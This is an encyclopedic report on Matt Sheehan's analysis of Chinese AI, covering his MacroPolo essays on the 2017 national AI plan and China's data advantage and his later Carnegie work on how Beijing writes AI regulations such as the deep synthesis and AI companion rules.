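# Matt Sheehan's analysis of Chinese AI at MacroPolo

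## Who Matt Sheehan is and what MacroPolo published

Matt Sheehan is a researcher and former journalist who studies China's artificial intelligence (AI) industry and how the Chinese government makes policy for it. He is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Before that he was a fellow at MacroPolo, the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, where he wrote a series of short essays on Chinese and American AI between 2018 and 2020. In them he argued that Beijing's national AI plan was more like a wish list than a blueprint, that China's famous advantage in data was only partly real, and that it was hard to tell which country gained from the research and researchers moving between them.

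### From reporting to research

Sheehan grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to his author page at Counterpoint Press, and lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016. His biography at the Carnegie Endowment lists him as the first China correspondent of the WorldPost, an offshoot of the Huffington Post. Little of the reporting he now names as his favourite is about technology. One piece describes 39 hours among workers travelling home for the Lunar New Year. Another is about Liu Renwang, a villager who confessed to murder under torture and spent five years in prison.

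In MacroPolo's *Who Loses from Restricting Chinese Student Visas?* (2018), Sheehan wrote that he began reporting on ties between China and Silicon Valley in 2013. He recalled that he rarely met Chinese engineers then who had left good jobs at Google or Facebook to found companies in China. Five years later, he wrote, they were going home "in droves".

That traffic became the subject of his book, *The Transpacific Experiment: How China and California Collaborate and Compete for Our Future* (2019). Paul French, who interviewed Sheehan, summarised the book as arguing that deep and interdependent exchanges were growing, particularly in technology, even though political relations were sometimes rocky. The book focused mostly on California's dealings with China rather than on Washington and Beijing. Sheehan presented it on 10 September 2019 at the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. In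 a podcast for the same body, he discussed the obvious threat to his thesis, the attempts to treat technology as a security matter and to decouple the two countries' technology sectors. Those attempts were already well under way, and by October the US government had put the Chinese computer-vision company Megvii on its entity list, a trade blacklist, for its part in surveillance in Xinjiang, as Sheehan noted in MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019).

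Sheehan was publishing at Carnegie by 28 October 2021, the date of *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy* (Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson, 2021). The article concerns technical standards, the specifications that let products from different makers work together. In a passage that would have fitted Sheehan's MacroPolo essays, the three wrote that when Beijing issues a document of this kind, officials see a chance to prove themselves, companies see a chance at subsidies, and a burst of activity almost inevitably follows. Sheehan now also co-directs the China AI Initiative. In his first Substack post, *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, he described his research as primarily about Chinese AI governance, specifically how the policymaking process works.

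### MacroPolo, 2017 to 2025

MacroPolo opened on 29 June 2017. Evan Feigenbaum, vice chairman of the Paulson Institute, signed the launch letter, which the speakers' agency WWSG carries as *Introducing MacroPolo* (2017). He promised research on China's political economy and its economic links with the United States, and named a team of seven that included Sheehan. The letter does not mention AI. The first products were an online tracker of the economic reforms the Chinese Communist Party had promised in 2013, and a guide meant to connect Chinese investors with American states. By 2019 technology had become a main area of research, and Sheehan was leading the team's work on US-China technology issues and specialising in AI.

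MacroPolo's essays typically took about five minutes to read. It also published maps, databases, a podcast and a directory of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee laid out like LinkedIn. Interviewed for the Paulson Institute's *MacroPolo Turns Three*, the research fellow Houze Song named "data-driven, fact-based research" as the think tank's strength, and the director, Damien Ma, said he hoped to bring balanced, empirical work to a polarised debate. On its "About" page, MacroPolo complained that the intense focus on rivalry between the United States and China obscured how multinational their technology supply chains were, and tended to hype each side's capabilities. When Ma collected some of the essays in a book, *China's Economic Arrival* (2020), the publisher pointed out that none of them focused on national security or geopolitics. That narrowing was deliberate, and Sheehan's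 essays contain very little about military AI.

Short essays spread easily, but the format limits what they can prove, and Sheehan's frameworks are often more useful than the scores he gives within them. MacroPolo published his *Much Ado About Data* in July 2019, and the South China Morning Post covered it that week in *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* The essay compared the two countries on five dimensions of data, but Sheehan called his own assessments "relatively subjective" and asked readers to suggest ways of measuring the dimensions.

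MacroPolo closed after eight years. In its closing notice, the team said only that the Paulson Institute would focus its independent research on supporting its own programmes, and that the website would remain as an archive. The newest piece listed there, on Chinese nuclear fusion, is dated 28 January 2025, so MacroPolo closed after that date. The archive's domain now carries altered versions of the essays under their old titles, including a copy of *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* that is dated February 2018 but includes figures from 2024.

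### What the 2017 AI plan promised, and how Americans read it

In July 2017, within weeks of MacroPolo's launch, China's State Council (in effect the country's cabinet) issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Its main goal was to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Sheehan explained in MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) that the plan called for Chinese AI to reach globally advanced levels by 2020, achieve some world-leading breakthroughs by 2025 and be the clear world leader by 2030.

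The State Council also wanted an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, about $160 billion at the time, and related industries worth more than 10 trillion yuan, or $1.6 trillion. The consultancy PwC estimated that AI would add $7 trillion to the Chinese economy by 2030, equal to 26.1% of GDP, but that figure covers the whole economy, so it is hard to compare with a target for one industry. Sheehan called these estimates "hand-wavy" but thought them worth quoting because they gave a sense of the prize that Chinese officials believed they were pursuing.

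The plan alarmed people in the United States. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, cited it as proof that China threatened to overtake the United States in AI. High-ranking military leaders and AI entrepreneurs cited it as evidence that America was falling behind in this century's "space race". The plan's target for 2030 was evidence of what the Chinese government wanted, but it didn't show how good Chinese laboratories were in 2017. The government followed up in December 2017, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year action plan, which the DigiChina project at New America, a Washington think tank, translated into English.

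Specialists disagreed about how to interpret the State Council's plan. *Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations a month after the plan's release, described it as China's opening salvo in a global race to dominate AI and predicted that Beijing would rely on old-school, centrally guided economic development. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), writing for DigiChina, took nearly the opposite view, arguing that government efforts so far were riding a wave of private-sector development already well under way. They also asked whether the plan would go the way of earlier state campaigns for the "internet of things" (2008) and "big data" (2013), which appeared to have petered out. In March 2018 Jeffrey Ding, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a full report on the Chinese strategy, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018).

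Sheehan's essay came out on 12 February 2018, about two weeks before Triolo and Goodrich's paper, and takes the same side of the argument. He wrote that the real energy was with private companies, and that the central government was giving local officials a wish list and reasons to work through it.

This dispute was about whether Beijing or private companies drive Chinese AI. If Beijing does, the targets in the plan are a fair guide to where the country is heading. If private companies do, it makes more sense to study the companies, the people they can hire and the data they hold, and to treat government as one influence among several, as MacroPolo's next project did.

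### ChinAI: data, talent, companies and the plan

ChinAI was a set of interactive web pages on what a country needs to be strong in AI. It dates from about the end of 2018, since its company profiles give figures "as of November 2018". It is unrelated to Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of the same name, which MIT Technology Review's *The future of China's AI industry* (2019) mentions.

The pages of MacroPolo's ChinAI carry no byline. Sheehan probably had a large part in the project, since he led the think tank's technology research and the section on government policy closely follows his February essay. But he was not the only one there to think in these terms. MacroPolo's *The AI Race Is Wide Open, If America Remains Open* uses nearly the same building blocks and appears to be by his colleague Joy Dantong Ma, whom MacroPolo (2019) credits with the analysis of conference authors that the essay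 relies on. This report therefore credits ChinAI to MacroPolo.

The starting point, in MacroPolo's *Intro*, is deep learning, the technique behind much of the AI then in use. Engineers build an artificial neural network, an algorithm loosely modelled on the connections in a brain, and train it on large amounts of digital data until it performs a specific task very accurately. The task might be diagnosing a disease, making a home loan or conducting a drone strike, and for that reason MacroPolo called AI an "omni-use technology". To apply it at scale a country needs four things, which the project explained by comparing AI to a rocket:

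- Data is the fuel.
- Talent, meaning people such as machine-learning PhDs and algorithm engineers, corresponds to the rocket scientists, who design the rocket and add the fuel.
- AI companies are the rocket companies, which gather the data, employ the scientists and commercialise the rockets.
- The government plan is the policy environment in which those companies act, from subsidies and launch regulations to building codes and public partnerships.

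MacroPolo's *The Data* separates breadth (how many users a company has), depth (how much it knows about each), quality (how well the data is structured and labelled) and diversity (how varied the users are). MacroPolo judged that Chinese companies often trailed their American peers in quality and diversity, and that their strength was depth. The page illustrated this depth with a mock-up of the wallet inside WeChat, Tencent's messaging app with more than a billion monthly users. Readers could press buttons for taxis, utilities, loans or food delivery to see what data each service collected from one person. The page also covered street cameras, describing how Alibaba used their footage to manage traffic in Hangzhou and how the authorities in Xinjiang combined facial recognition with policing in a campaign of surveillance and detention against the Uyghurs.

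Talent looked like China's weak point in AI, possibly "the key stumbling block". MacroPolo's *The Talent* reported that Chinese universities were climbing the rankings by number of papers at top conferences, but that few researchers based in China gave oral presentations at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that accepted about 1% of submissions for that format. A significant portion of the researchers who wrote those top papers had taken their first degrees in China, but they were mostly working or studying elsewhere. The problem was therefore less a shortage of able Chinese researchers than that so many had left, and Beijing hoped to bring them back.

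The project described companies more than it scored them. MacroPolo's *The Companies* profiles 34 firms. Eight are "tech giants" such as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, and the rest are start-ups, many of which worked on facial recognition, medical imaging, speech or self-driving vehicles. MacroPolo reported an enormous boom in start-ups and expected alliances and rivalries among the giants and investors to shape the sector. A count from the same winter supports the point about alliances. According to MIT Technology Review, the Chinese outlet Huxiu found that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had invested in 53% of the country's 190 major AI companies.

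The fourth verdict concerned the government. MacroPolo's *The Plan* describes the national goal as a signal to mayors, university presidents and provincial transport chiefs that promoting AI will be rewarded. They had responded by buying AI products, subsidising companies and adapting roads and rules. MacroPolo expected some of the projects to fail and others to distort markets, and noted that many were expanding the surveillance state. Nearly all the local effort went into applications. The project concluded that it "remains to be seen" whether the plan could also produce the research breakthroughs it called for.

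Together, the four verdicts describe a country that was good at applying AI and weaker at inventing it. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2018, but the model behind it had two faults. The rocket comparison is inconsistent with MacroPolo's own page on data, because more fuel takes a rocket further, while the page treats quantity as only one of several features of data. The model also left out computing hardware, a gap MacroPolo acknowledged from the start. MacroPolo's *What's Next* announced a fifth building block, semiconductors, where China lagged and depended heavily on American manufacturers, as Washington had shown in early 2018 when it briefly banned US suppliers from selling to the telecoms company ZTE.

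The same page described a planned section on AI safety, which would cover what people in China thought about the risk of losing control of powerful AI systems, and whether competition with the United States might rush unsafe systems into use. The archived introduction still lists both chips and safety as work for the coming months.

### The main publications by date

Sheehan wrote the items below, except where the entry gives MacroPolo as the author.

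- **12 February 2018:** *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* presents the 2017 AI plan as a wish list for local officials.
- **31 May 2018:** *Who Loses from Restricting Chinese Student Visas?* weighs what each country would lose if fewer Chinese graduate students came to America.
- **Late 2018:** ChinAI, by MacroPolo, sets out the four-part model.
- **28 May 2019:** MacroPolo charts the Chinese-born authors at NeurIPS 2018.
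- **16 July 2019:** *Much Ado About Data* divides data into quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access.
- **2019:** *The Transpacific Experiment*, the book on California and China.
- **21 October 2019:** *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* traces the careers behind ResNet, a much-cited advance from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory.
- **February 2020:** Sheehan's chapter in *China's Economic Arrival* deals with visas and the competition for Chinese technical talent.
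- **2020:** The Global AI Talent Tracker, by MacroPolo, maps where top AI researchers come from and where they work; Sheehan lists it among his favourite work.
- **26 October 2020:** "Fragile Tech Superpower" is Sheehan's chapter on technology in *Forecast 2025* by Ma, Song and colleagues (2020).

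## The 2017 AI plan as a wish list, and the later work on how China makes AI policy

### The argument of the 2018 essay

Sheehan's 2018 essay for MacroPolo begins by comparing China's 2017 AI plan to its high-speed railway, a comparison he thought misled people. In about a decade the Chinese central government spent around $360 billion on 13,670 miles of high-speed railway, more than the rest of the world combined. Anyone with the railway in mind would expect Beijing to pick a goal for AI, pay for it and build it. Sheehan accepted that the two look alike on paper, since the central government set an ambitious goal for each. But central officials designed the railway and state-owned enterprises built most of it, while AI depended on private companies, which Beijing had to steer because it did not directly command them.

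Sheehan thought the plan's layout showed how. In English translation, the "Strategic Objectives" section is 530 words long and contains the goals that foreign readers noticed. The "Focus Tasks" section is 6,704 words long and lists hundreds of things the government wanted, such as maritime robots, smart parcel sorting and smart fisheries. Rogier Creemers, a scholar who helped translate the plan, called it a "Santa's list" with little about how to get the presents except by spending money. Sheehan agreed with the description but thought Creemers underrated the method. A mayor can do more about smart fisheries than about leading the world in AI by 2030. AI also has too many uses for any ministry to plan them all, so it makes sense to hand out a long list and let local officials choose.

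Officials had a reason to choose something from the plan because the Communist Party evaluates them and promotes those who do well. Sheehan reasoned that the State Council's endorsement made AI a new way to stand out. This is the weakest step in his argument because the Party does not publish its criteria, as he acknowledged, and he gave no example of an official who was promoted because of an AI project.

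He was more specific about the tools, which were subsidies, public procurement and demonstration projects. Police in Beijing's Changping district, for example, bought person-tracking software for 2.75 million yuan ($437,000). The largest sums came from an economic development zone in Nanjing, which put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into a venture capital fund for AI and offered each firm that moved in 5 million yuan ($794,000) in research subsidies. If 100 firms came, the subsidies would cost 500 million yuan, a sixteenth of the fund, so most of the money was investment that the zone could hope to recover. Sheehan later described all these examples as publicly announced projects, so they are evidence of what officials promised, not what companies received.

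Sheehan allowed for exceptions. Beijing ran both the effort to build Chinese AI chips and the plan's military directives from the top. The Ministry of Science and Technology also named four large companies a "national team", although Sheehan thought the title mostly recognised positions they already held. He expected local efforts to far exceed these central ones, and to waste tens of billions of dollars.

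Sheehan predicted that the method would suit the plan's economic goals better than its scientific ones. Subsidies and government orders can speed up the spread of a technology that already works. Research breakthroughs are harder to produce this way, and Sheehan pointed out that deep learning came from a few researchers in a neglected part of the field.

### How the provinces took up the plan

Six years later, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh provided a much better test than Sheehan's handful of examples. In *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, they collected 580 provincial policy documents from 2017 to 2022 and compared their priorities with the national plan's.

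Much of what Khanal and colleagues found fits the description of the plan as a wish list. The State Council wanted core AI industries worth 150 billion yuan by 2020. The provinces' targets added up to 432 billion, nearly three times as much, although only about half the provinces set one. (Some of these figures, including Beijing's 112 billion, are estimates they worked back from targets for later years.) The provinces' priorities also differed from the central government's. The national plan mentions international competition or competitiveness 14 times and national security 8 times, while all the provincial plans together mention them 11 and 4 times. Anhui's plan cited competition as a main reason for acting, but the competition was with other Chinese provinces. Provincial documents also said far more about applications and enterprises than about basic theory, as Sheehan's forecast would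 suggest.

The response was less uniform than the essay implies. Guizhou and Jiangxi had plans within three months, but seven provinces and regions still had none in May 2023. Participation also didn't depend on wealth. Guangxi, one of the poorer regions, introduced 20 AI policies and used the plan to present itself as a base for AI cooperation with South-East Asia. The study is less convincing on why some provinces moved faster. Khanal and colleagues credit a combination of strong private companies, political influence (which they measured with a MacroPolo index) and weaker universities, and give Anhui as one of four examples. But Anhui took 623 days by their own count, longer than 17 of the 24 provinces that issued a plan.

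Counting documents can miss other ways that local governments support AI. Beijing is China's leading centre for AI, yet it comes last in this study, with a plan issued in May 2023. According to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), the municipal government and the Ministry of Science and Technology had already announced a joint programme and founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in November 2018. The academy planned to fund 300 leading researchers over three years and let them choose their own projects, apart from topics on an unpublished list. Only four of the first 65 worked in the private sector. So at least one local response funded basic research, though it had the support of a central ministry and could draw on some of the country's best universities.

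None of this establishes how much the 2017 plan changed. Singer and Sheehan (2025) report in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. The State Council didn't release the plan until July 2017, so the plan cannot explain the whole rise. The forecast about research has held up reasonably well. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Chinese developers were behind, despite five years of heavy investment. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that reached the frontier in early 2025, was a little-known start-up connected to a hedge fund. It may still have benefited indirectly from the plan, which Sheehan believes greatly enlarged China's AI research base.

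### The AI+ initiative and the shortage of money

On 26 August 2025 the State Council issued its policy for the AI+ initiative, which is meant to spread AI through industry, science, consumption, public services and government. It calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Sheehan asked several people what these percentages measure, including Chinese people with a legal or policy background, and got different answers. He thinks the numbers hardly matter, because the policy works by "call-and-response", in which the leadership signals a priority and officials, companies and investors respond with projects of their own. To illustrate the response, he reprinted the passage about Changping, Nanjing and the other places from his 2018 MacroPolo essay.

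He also argued, as he had not in 2018, that call-and-response worked when capital was plentiful and private investors followed the government's lead because they expected to get rich. His bearish case is that neither condition still holds. Local governments used to raise large sums by selling land, but that income has fallen. Government revenue was about 25% of GDP in 2015, and the Rhodium Group, a research firm, projected about 19% for 2025. Private investment in Chinese AI companies peaked in 2021 at roughly $25 billion across 974 deals and had fallen to $8.6 billion across 510 by 2024. Many investors had also lost trust in the government during its crackdown on technology companies. It is also much harder to fit AI into a factory than to get a restaurant to take orders and payments through an app.

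One reason for optimism is that most of the experiments would begin in the richest places, such as Shanghai and Shenzhen, which are less short of cash. Some useful measures also cost almost nothing. The policy gives officials political cover to try things, and it may encourage judges to let AI companies train on copyrighted work. It also puts science first among its six priority areas, although Sheehan said he did not know what was holding back the use of AI in research.

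Sheehan took the bearish side, but his own work with Scott Singer, his co-director at Carnegie's China AI Initiative, provides some evidence against him. In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan observed that indebted local governments and state-owned enterprises were rushing to adopt DeepSeek's models, much as they had rushed into AI after 2017. Officials evidently still respond when money is short, though Sheehan cited an assessment of that adoption as "shallow, narrow, and slow".

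His prediction is also hard to test, because the successful spread of AI through China's economy would not count against it. He saw a decent chance of this happening within five to ten years, perhaps faster than in the United States, but said he would credit an economic recovery, cheaper integration and the tenacity of Chinese entrepreneurs. A fairer test would be whether local spending on AI rises in the first two years, when he thinks such policies have most of their effect.

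### From promoting AI to restraining it

In a 2026 interview with aiproem, *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*, Sheehan said he mostly compared the two countries' capabilities from 2017 to 2020, then turned to governance in 2021, when China began to regulate algorithms. He was betting that if China stayed near the frontier, its domestic rules would also matter abroad.

The later work covers a different set of documents. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) leaves out national policies that mainly stimulate the AI industry, and includes the 2017 plan only because the plan also contains a timetable for regulation. The wish-list essay follows a document from Beijing down to the mayors, while the Carnegie papers work backward from a finished regulation, breaking it into its terms and requirements and tracing each one to whoever first proposed it. Both arguments play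 down the role of top leaders, but this is a similarity of method and does not make the later argument a development of the earlier one. When Sheehan described what his approach built on, he credited an international community of scholars of Chinese technology policy and did not mention the MacroPolo essay.

His model, which he calls a "policy funnel," has four layers. A change in the world, such as a new product or a scandal, creates a problem. Party ideology and the views of Xi Jinping, China's leader, determine how officials understand the problem. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies then argue about solutions, and finally the ministries write the rules. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers.

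The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, was the most important agency for the first AI regulations. Sheehan (2024) describes its usual procedure in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*. One bureau writes a draft, sometimes after consulting more than a hundred experts, and circulates it inside the CAC and then to other ministries. The CAC publishes the draft for comment, revises it, consults the ministries again and issues the final version, often co-signed by other agencies.

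Sheehan's most surprising claim is that Xi has not directed these rules in detail. He notes that state media did not describe Xi as directing them, and that they lack the uncompromising style of policies Xi is known to have shaped. Stronger evidence comes from China's 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which contains an article protecting workers scheduled by algorithms. That article has no obvious connection with online content, the CAC's main concern. Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that it came from a September 2020 magazine exposé about food-delivery riders who ran red lights to meet the delivery times set by their apps. The state was much less receptive to the riders themselves, and police often detained the leaders of their strikes.

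### How face-swapping led to the deep synthesis rules

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulators' term for using techniques such as deep learning to generate or alter text, images, audio and video. The regulation on it goes back to February 2019, when an internet user called Face Change Bro replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip went viral, and within two days the user had removed it and apologised. In April a legislative subcommittee proposed changes to the civil code to stop people faking someone's likeness by technical means. The CAC meanwhile had an industry alliance set up a committee to study deepfakes and how to detect them.

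In August 2019 a face-swapping app, Zao, became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and the public began to worry about privacy and misinformation. By November the CAC and two other agencies had issued rules requiring conspicuous labels on false audio and video made with deep learning. Sheehan thinks the agencies wrote them in a hurry, and the rules were vague about what they covered.

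Tencent had plans for AI-generated media and good reason to fear stricter rules. In a May 2020 report, its research institute called "deepfake" an unscientific label that stigmatised the technology, and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. Chinese state media had never used that term before. The Party's Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" when it called for regulation that December, but the CAC's draft of January 2022 used Tencent's term. The CAC and two ministries signed the final regulation on 25 November 2022, and it took effect on 10 January 2023. Providers must put a watermark in all generated content and a visible label on anything that might mislead the public. They must also remind users to get a person's consent before editing that person's face or voice.

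Sheehan could not find out how the term got into the draft. Tencent may have lobbied for it, or the drafters may just have picked it up. He also suspects the report partly backfired, because it described many uses beyond face-swapping, including generated text, and the regulation covers them too. Five days after the signing, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the CAC soon decided it needed another regulation.

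### Changing views of safety, and four policy eras

In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) took up a subject on which MacroPolo had once planned a section. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who calls for *anquan* may be thinking of censorship or hacking. Sheehan therefore looked for more specific statements. In 2021 Wen Gao, a computer scientist who has lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper warning that AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities would be catastrophic without countermeasures. In 2023 Andrew Yao, probably China's most respected computer scientist, joined Western colleagues in warning of human extinction.

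In July 2024, the Party leadership then called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's best evidence for what this meant is the phrase's place in the document, near disaster prevention, drug safety and biosecurity, while a separate section covers generated content. He did not claim to know which risks the leaders had in mind. He told aiproem that by 2026 discussion of the subject had grown, but China still had no binding rules on catastrophic risks. He was fairly confident that Chinese companies tested their models much less thoroughly than OpenAI or Anthropic did.

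Concern about jobs grew faster. In early 2024 a group of Chinese policy specialists, asked by Sheehan to rank seven risks from AI, put its effect on labour sixth. About a year later some of them had changed their minds. Two of his contacts traced the change to events in Wuhan, where a taxi company had protested publicly against Baidu's driverless taxis and one of the vehicles then hit a pedestrian. Labour arbitration bodies have since declared that an employer may not dismiss someone because AI can do the job.

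Singer and Sheehan argue that these developments fit a larger pattern, in which the Party favours growth when it feels technologically weak and control when it feels strong.

| Era | Leading agency | Main policy | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Ministry of Science and Technology | 2017 AI plan | Growth around 6.5% a year |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | CAC | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 |
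| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission | Generative AI rules, softened after experts and companies objected | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 |
| Crossroads, from early 2025 | Not yet clear | Rules on labelling AI-generated content | Venture funding for AI start-ups down by almost half in early 2025 |

The eras are a useful guide to which agency had the most influence, but the explanation for them is less convincing. Singer and Sheehan say that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, when DeepSeek succeeded in a weak economy. Yet in the Go-Go era the economy was growing well while China still saw itself as behind in technology, and the crackdown began in 2020, a year of very slow growth. Four periods are also too few to establish a cycle. In the 2026 interview, Sheehan treated the period since 2023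 as a single era in which the government was shifting back towards development, with the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, as a counterweight to the CAC.

### The rules on AI companions

At the end of 2025 the CAC published draft rules on "anthropomorphic" AI, meaning products that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, saw the rules as a move beyond censorship towards addressing wider social harms. The draft required providers to look for signs of addiction, remind users to take a break after two hours and have a human take over the conversation if a user clearly raised self-harm. Chinese policy specialists had often discussed an American lawsuit over a teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot.

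The most expensive requirement for companies was to get each user's separate consent before training models on their conversations. Existing standards only required companies to let users opt out. Singer and Sheehan expected the CAC to soften or drop the consent requirement, since almost all Chinese AI companies train on user conversations.

They also doubted that the CAC would apply such strict rules to every chatbot, even though the draft's definition was broad enough to allow it. Regulators might instead cover a type of behaviour and leave the details to technical standards, as they had for many details of the generative AI rules. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps write such standards, had proposed applying the rules to any conversation that met two of three criteria: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, what it recognises affects its answers, and it replies in a structured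 empathetic style.

The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026. Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that it applies to services that provide "continuous" emotional interaction. The draft's definition did not include that qualification, which suggests that the CAC narrowed the scope. The rules took effect on 15 July, according to Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the National Development and Reform Commission second among the five agencies, after the CAC, the same place it had on the 2023 generative AI rules.

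## Whether China has a data advantage, and what "AI race" means

### Data as oil

Analysts in the late 2010s often named data as a core strength of Chinese AI. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and author of *AI Superpowers*, said that in the age of AI, "data is the new oil" and China "the new Saudi Arabia". *Messier than Oil*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes his line. Axios' *China is accumulating a growing share of the world's data library* (2019) reported that China's store of data was growing 3% faster than the global average, and called it an enormous asset for training facial recognition.

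Sheehan helped make a version of this argument before he criticised it. In autumn 2018 he and Lee wrote the essay *China's Rise in Artificial Intelligence* for the Hoover Institution's *Governance in an Emerging New World*. They too compared data to oil. They argued that AI had moved from an "age of discovery" to an "age of implementation". Deep learning had already been invented, so companies mostly had to apply it. Competent engineers with a lot of data would generally beat the world's best scientists with less, which favoured whoever held the most user data.

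Lee and Sheehan compared Chinese and American data using three of the four dimensions from MacroPolo's ChinAI page. They found the countries about even on breadth, with America ahead on quality and China ahead on depth. They noted that Chinese users accounted for 68% of rides on shared bikes and ride-hailing services. They left chips out of the analysis as too technical and uncertain. They also conceded that another breakthrough as large as deep learning could return the advantage to American research laboratories, at least for a while.

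### The five dimensions

By July 2019, when MacroPolo published *Much Ado About Data*, Sheehan had identified five dimensions of data. He still called data a fuel, but now compared it mainly to labour. A country's economy depends on how many workers it has, but also on how skilled they are, how they are organised and whether they can move to where employers need them.

Either more data or better data can make an AI system more accurate, so Sheehan argues that we can't judge which country is ahead by the total amount alone and must compare the features that affect what data can do. The South China Morning Post reported the ratings below.

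| Dimension | What it means | Sheehan's example | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many users supply data | WeChat had 1.1 billion users and Facebook 2.3 billion | Tie |
| Depth | How many kinds of behaviour a company records for each user | Bike trips, meals and appointments that people book by phone | China |
| Quality | How accurate the data is, and whether computers can easily read it | A digital database of diagnoses is useful for training; thousands of handwritten slips are not | United States |
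| Diversity | How varied the people in the data are | A system trained on a billion Chinese faces may struggle in Ethiopia or Norway | United States |
| Access | Whether companies and officials can collect data in public spaces | Street cameras supply city traffic projects and the police | China |

Sheehan rated the two countries even on quantity of data, although Facebook had more than twice as many users as WeChat. He weighed the faster growth Chinese companies could get from 800 million internet users at home against the larger potential user base American companies had because they recruited users all over the world.

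He also qualified China's lead in access to data. Many of its street cameras had no AI, and even those that did often could not store their footage or combine it with other data.

### Three uses of data

The framework works best for face recognition. Chinese companies get hundreds of millions of face scans through their work with the police, so their systems should be very good at recognising people in China. Because the scans lack diversity, the systems should have more trouble recognising people abroad. Someone could test both predictions by running the same system on Chinese, Ethiopian and Norwegian faces.

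The depth of data on each user matters most for shopping recommendations. An app that has data on what you eat, where you cycle and how you pay can probably predict your next purchase better than one that has only your searches. China did have a lead in depth, but it was local, because data on what someone in Chengdu eats for lunch is little help in selling to someone in Chicago. Sheehan thought the lead might extend to some other countries, since Chinese companies had detailed data on everyone from Shanghai's elite to poor farmers in Guizhou, which might help them sell to people with similar incomes in Indonesia or India.

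A language model trained on web text is much harder to fit into Sheehan's framework. The developer's own user numbers hardly matter, because the text comes from other people's websites, and detailed data on each user matters even less. Quality and diversity still apply, since the model needs accurate text in many languages. But the framework doesn't measure whether competitors can get the same data. Sheehan's "access" comes closest, but he used it for cameras and public spaces. This omission has become important. According to *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff report for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, the leading developers have largely exhausted the open web, and public text now gives nobody much of an advantage.

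Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers, does not clearly fit any of the five dimensions either. In testimony to the same commission, Cory (2026) treated it as a new part of China's strategy for acquiring data.

### Objections to the ratings

Sheehan conceded that his ratings are subjective, but a more serious problem is that they have no weights. Each country leads on two of the five ratings and they tie on the other. That would amount to a draw only if all five mattered equally, and the cases above suggest they never do. CSET's approach of comparing countries one application at a time is better. The country that first has data cleaned, labelled and ready for training has a head start in that application, however much data it has in total. CSET also concluded that China's commercial data would do little for its military AI, because military systems need data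 from the particular environments where they will operate.

The essay also keeps changing what it compares. It looks at companies for the quantity of data, partly at hospitals and government offices for quality, and at cities and their police for access. No Chinese developer can draw on all of these sources. The oil comparison fails most clearly here, since Saudi Arabia controls its oil through a state company, while China's large technology companies guard their data from one another and from the state's data exchanges.

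None of this makes the view Sheehan argued against correct, and the mistake had practical consequences. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese digital policy at New America, told the South China Morning Post that the "myth" of a Chinese data advantage was strengthening the case against privacy laws in the United States. If politicians believe that whoever has the most data wins, they will see any limit on collecting it as helping China.

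### The forecast about chips and talent

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had learned through reinforcement learning, using data it generated through simulation. Sheehan ended by predicting that if such methods proved widely useful, data might matter less, and advanced chips and research talent might matter more.

Chips came to matter more. In 2022 the United States banned exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Sheehan said in 2025 that these controls had many holes but had still left China short of computing power. The evidence on talent is less direct. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories had published innovations of their own. If he is right, copying American models does not explain Chinese developers'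 progress, and their researchers deserve much of the credit.

This did not happen quite as Sheehan described. Language models still needed enormous datasets, but these came mostly from the web rather than from users' phones. Now that developers have used up most of the web, some kinds of data have become more valuable. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's examples are company records, industrial operations, and measurements from machines and sensors, which developers can't scrape.

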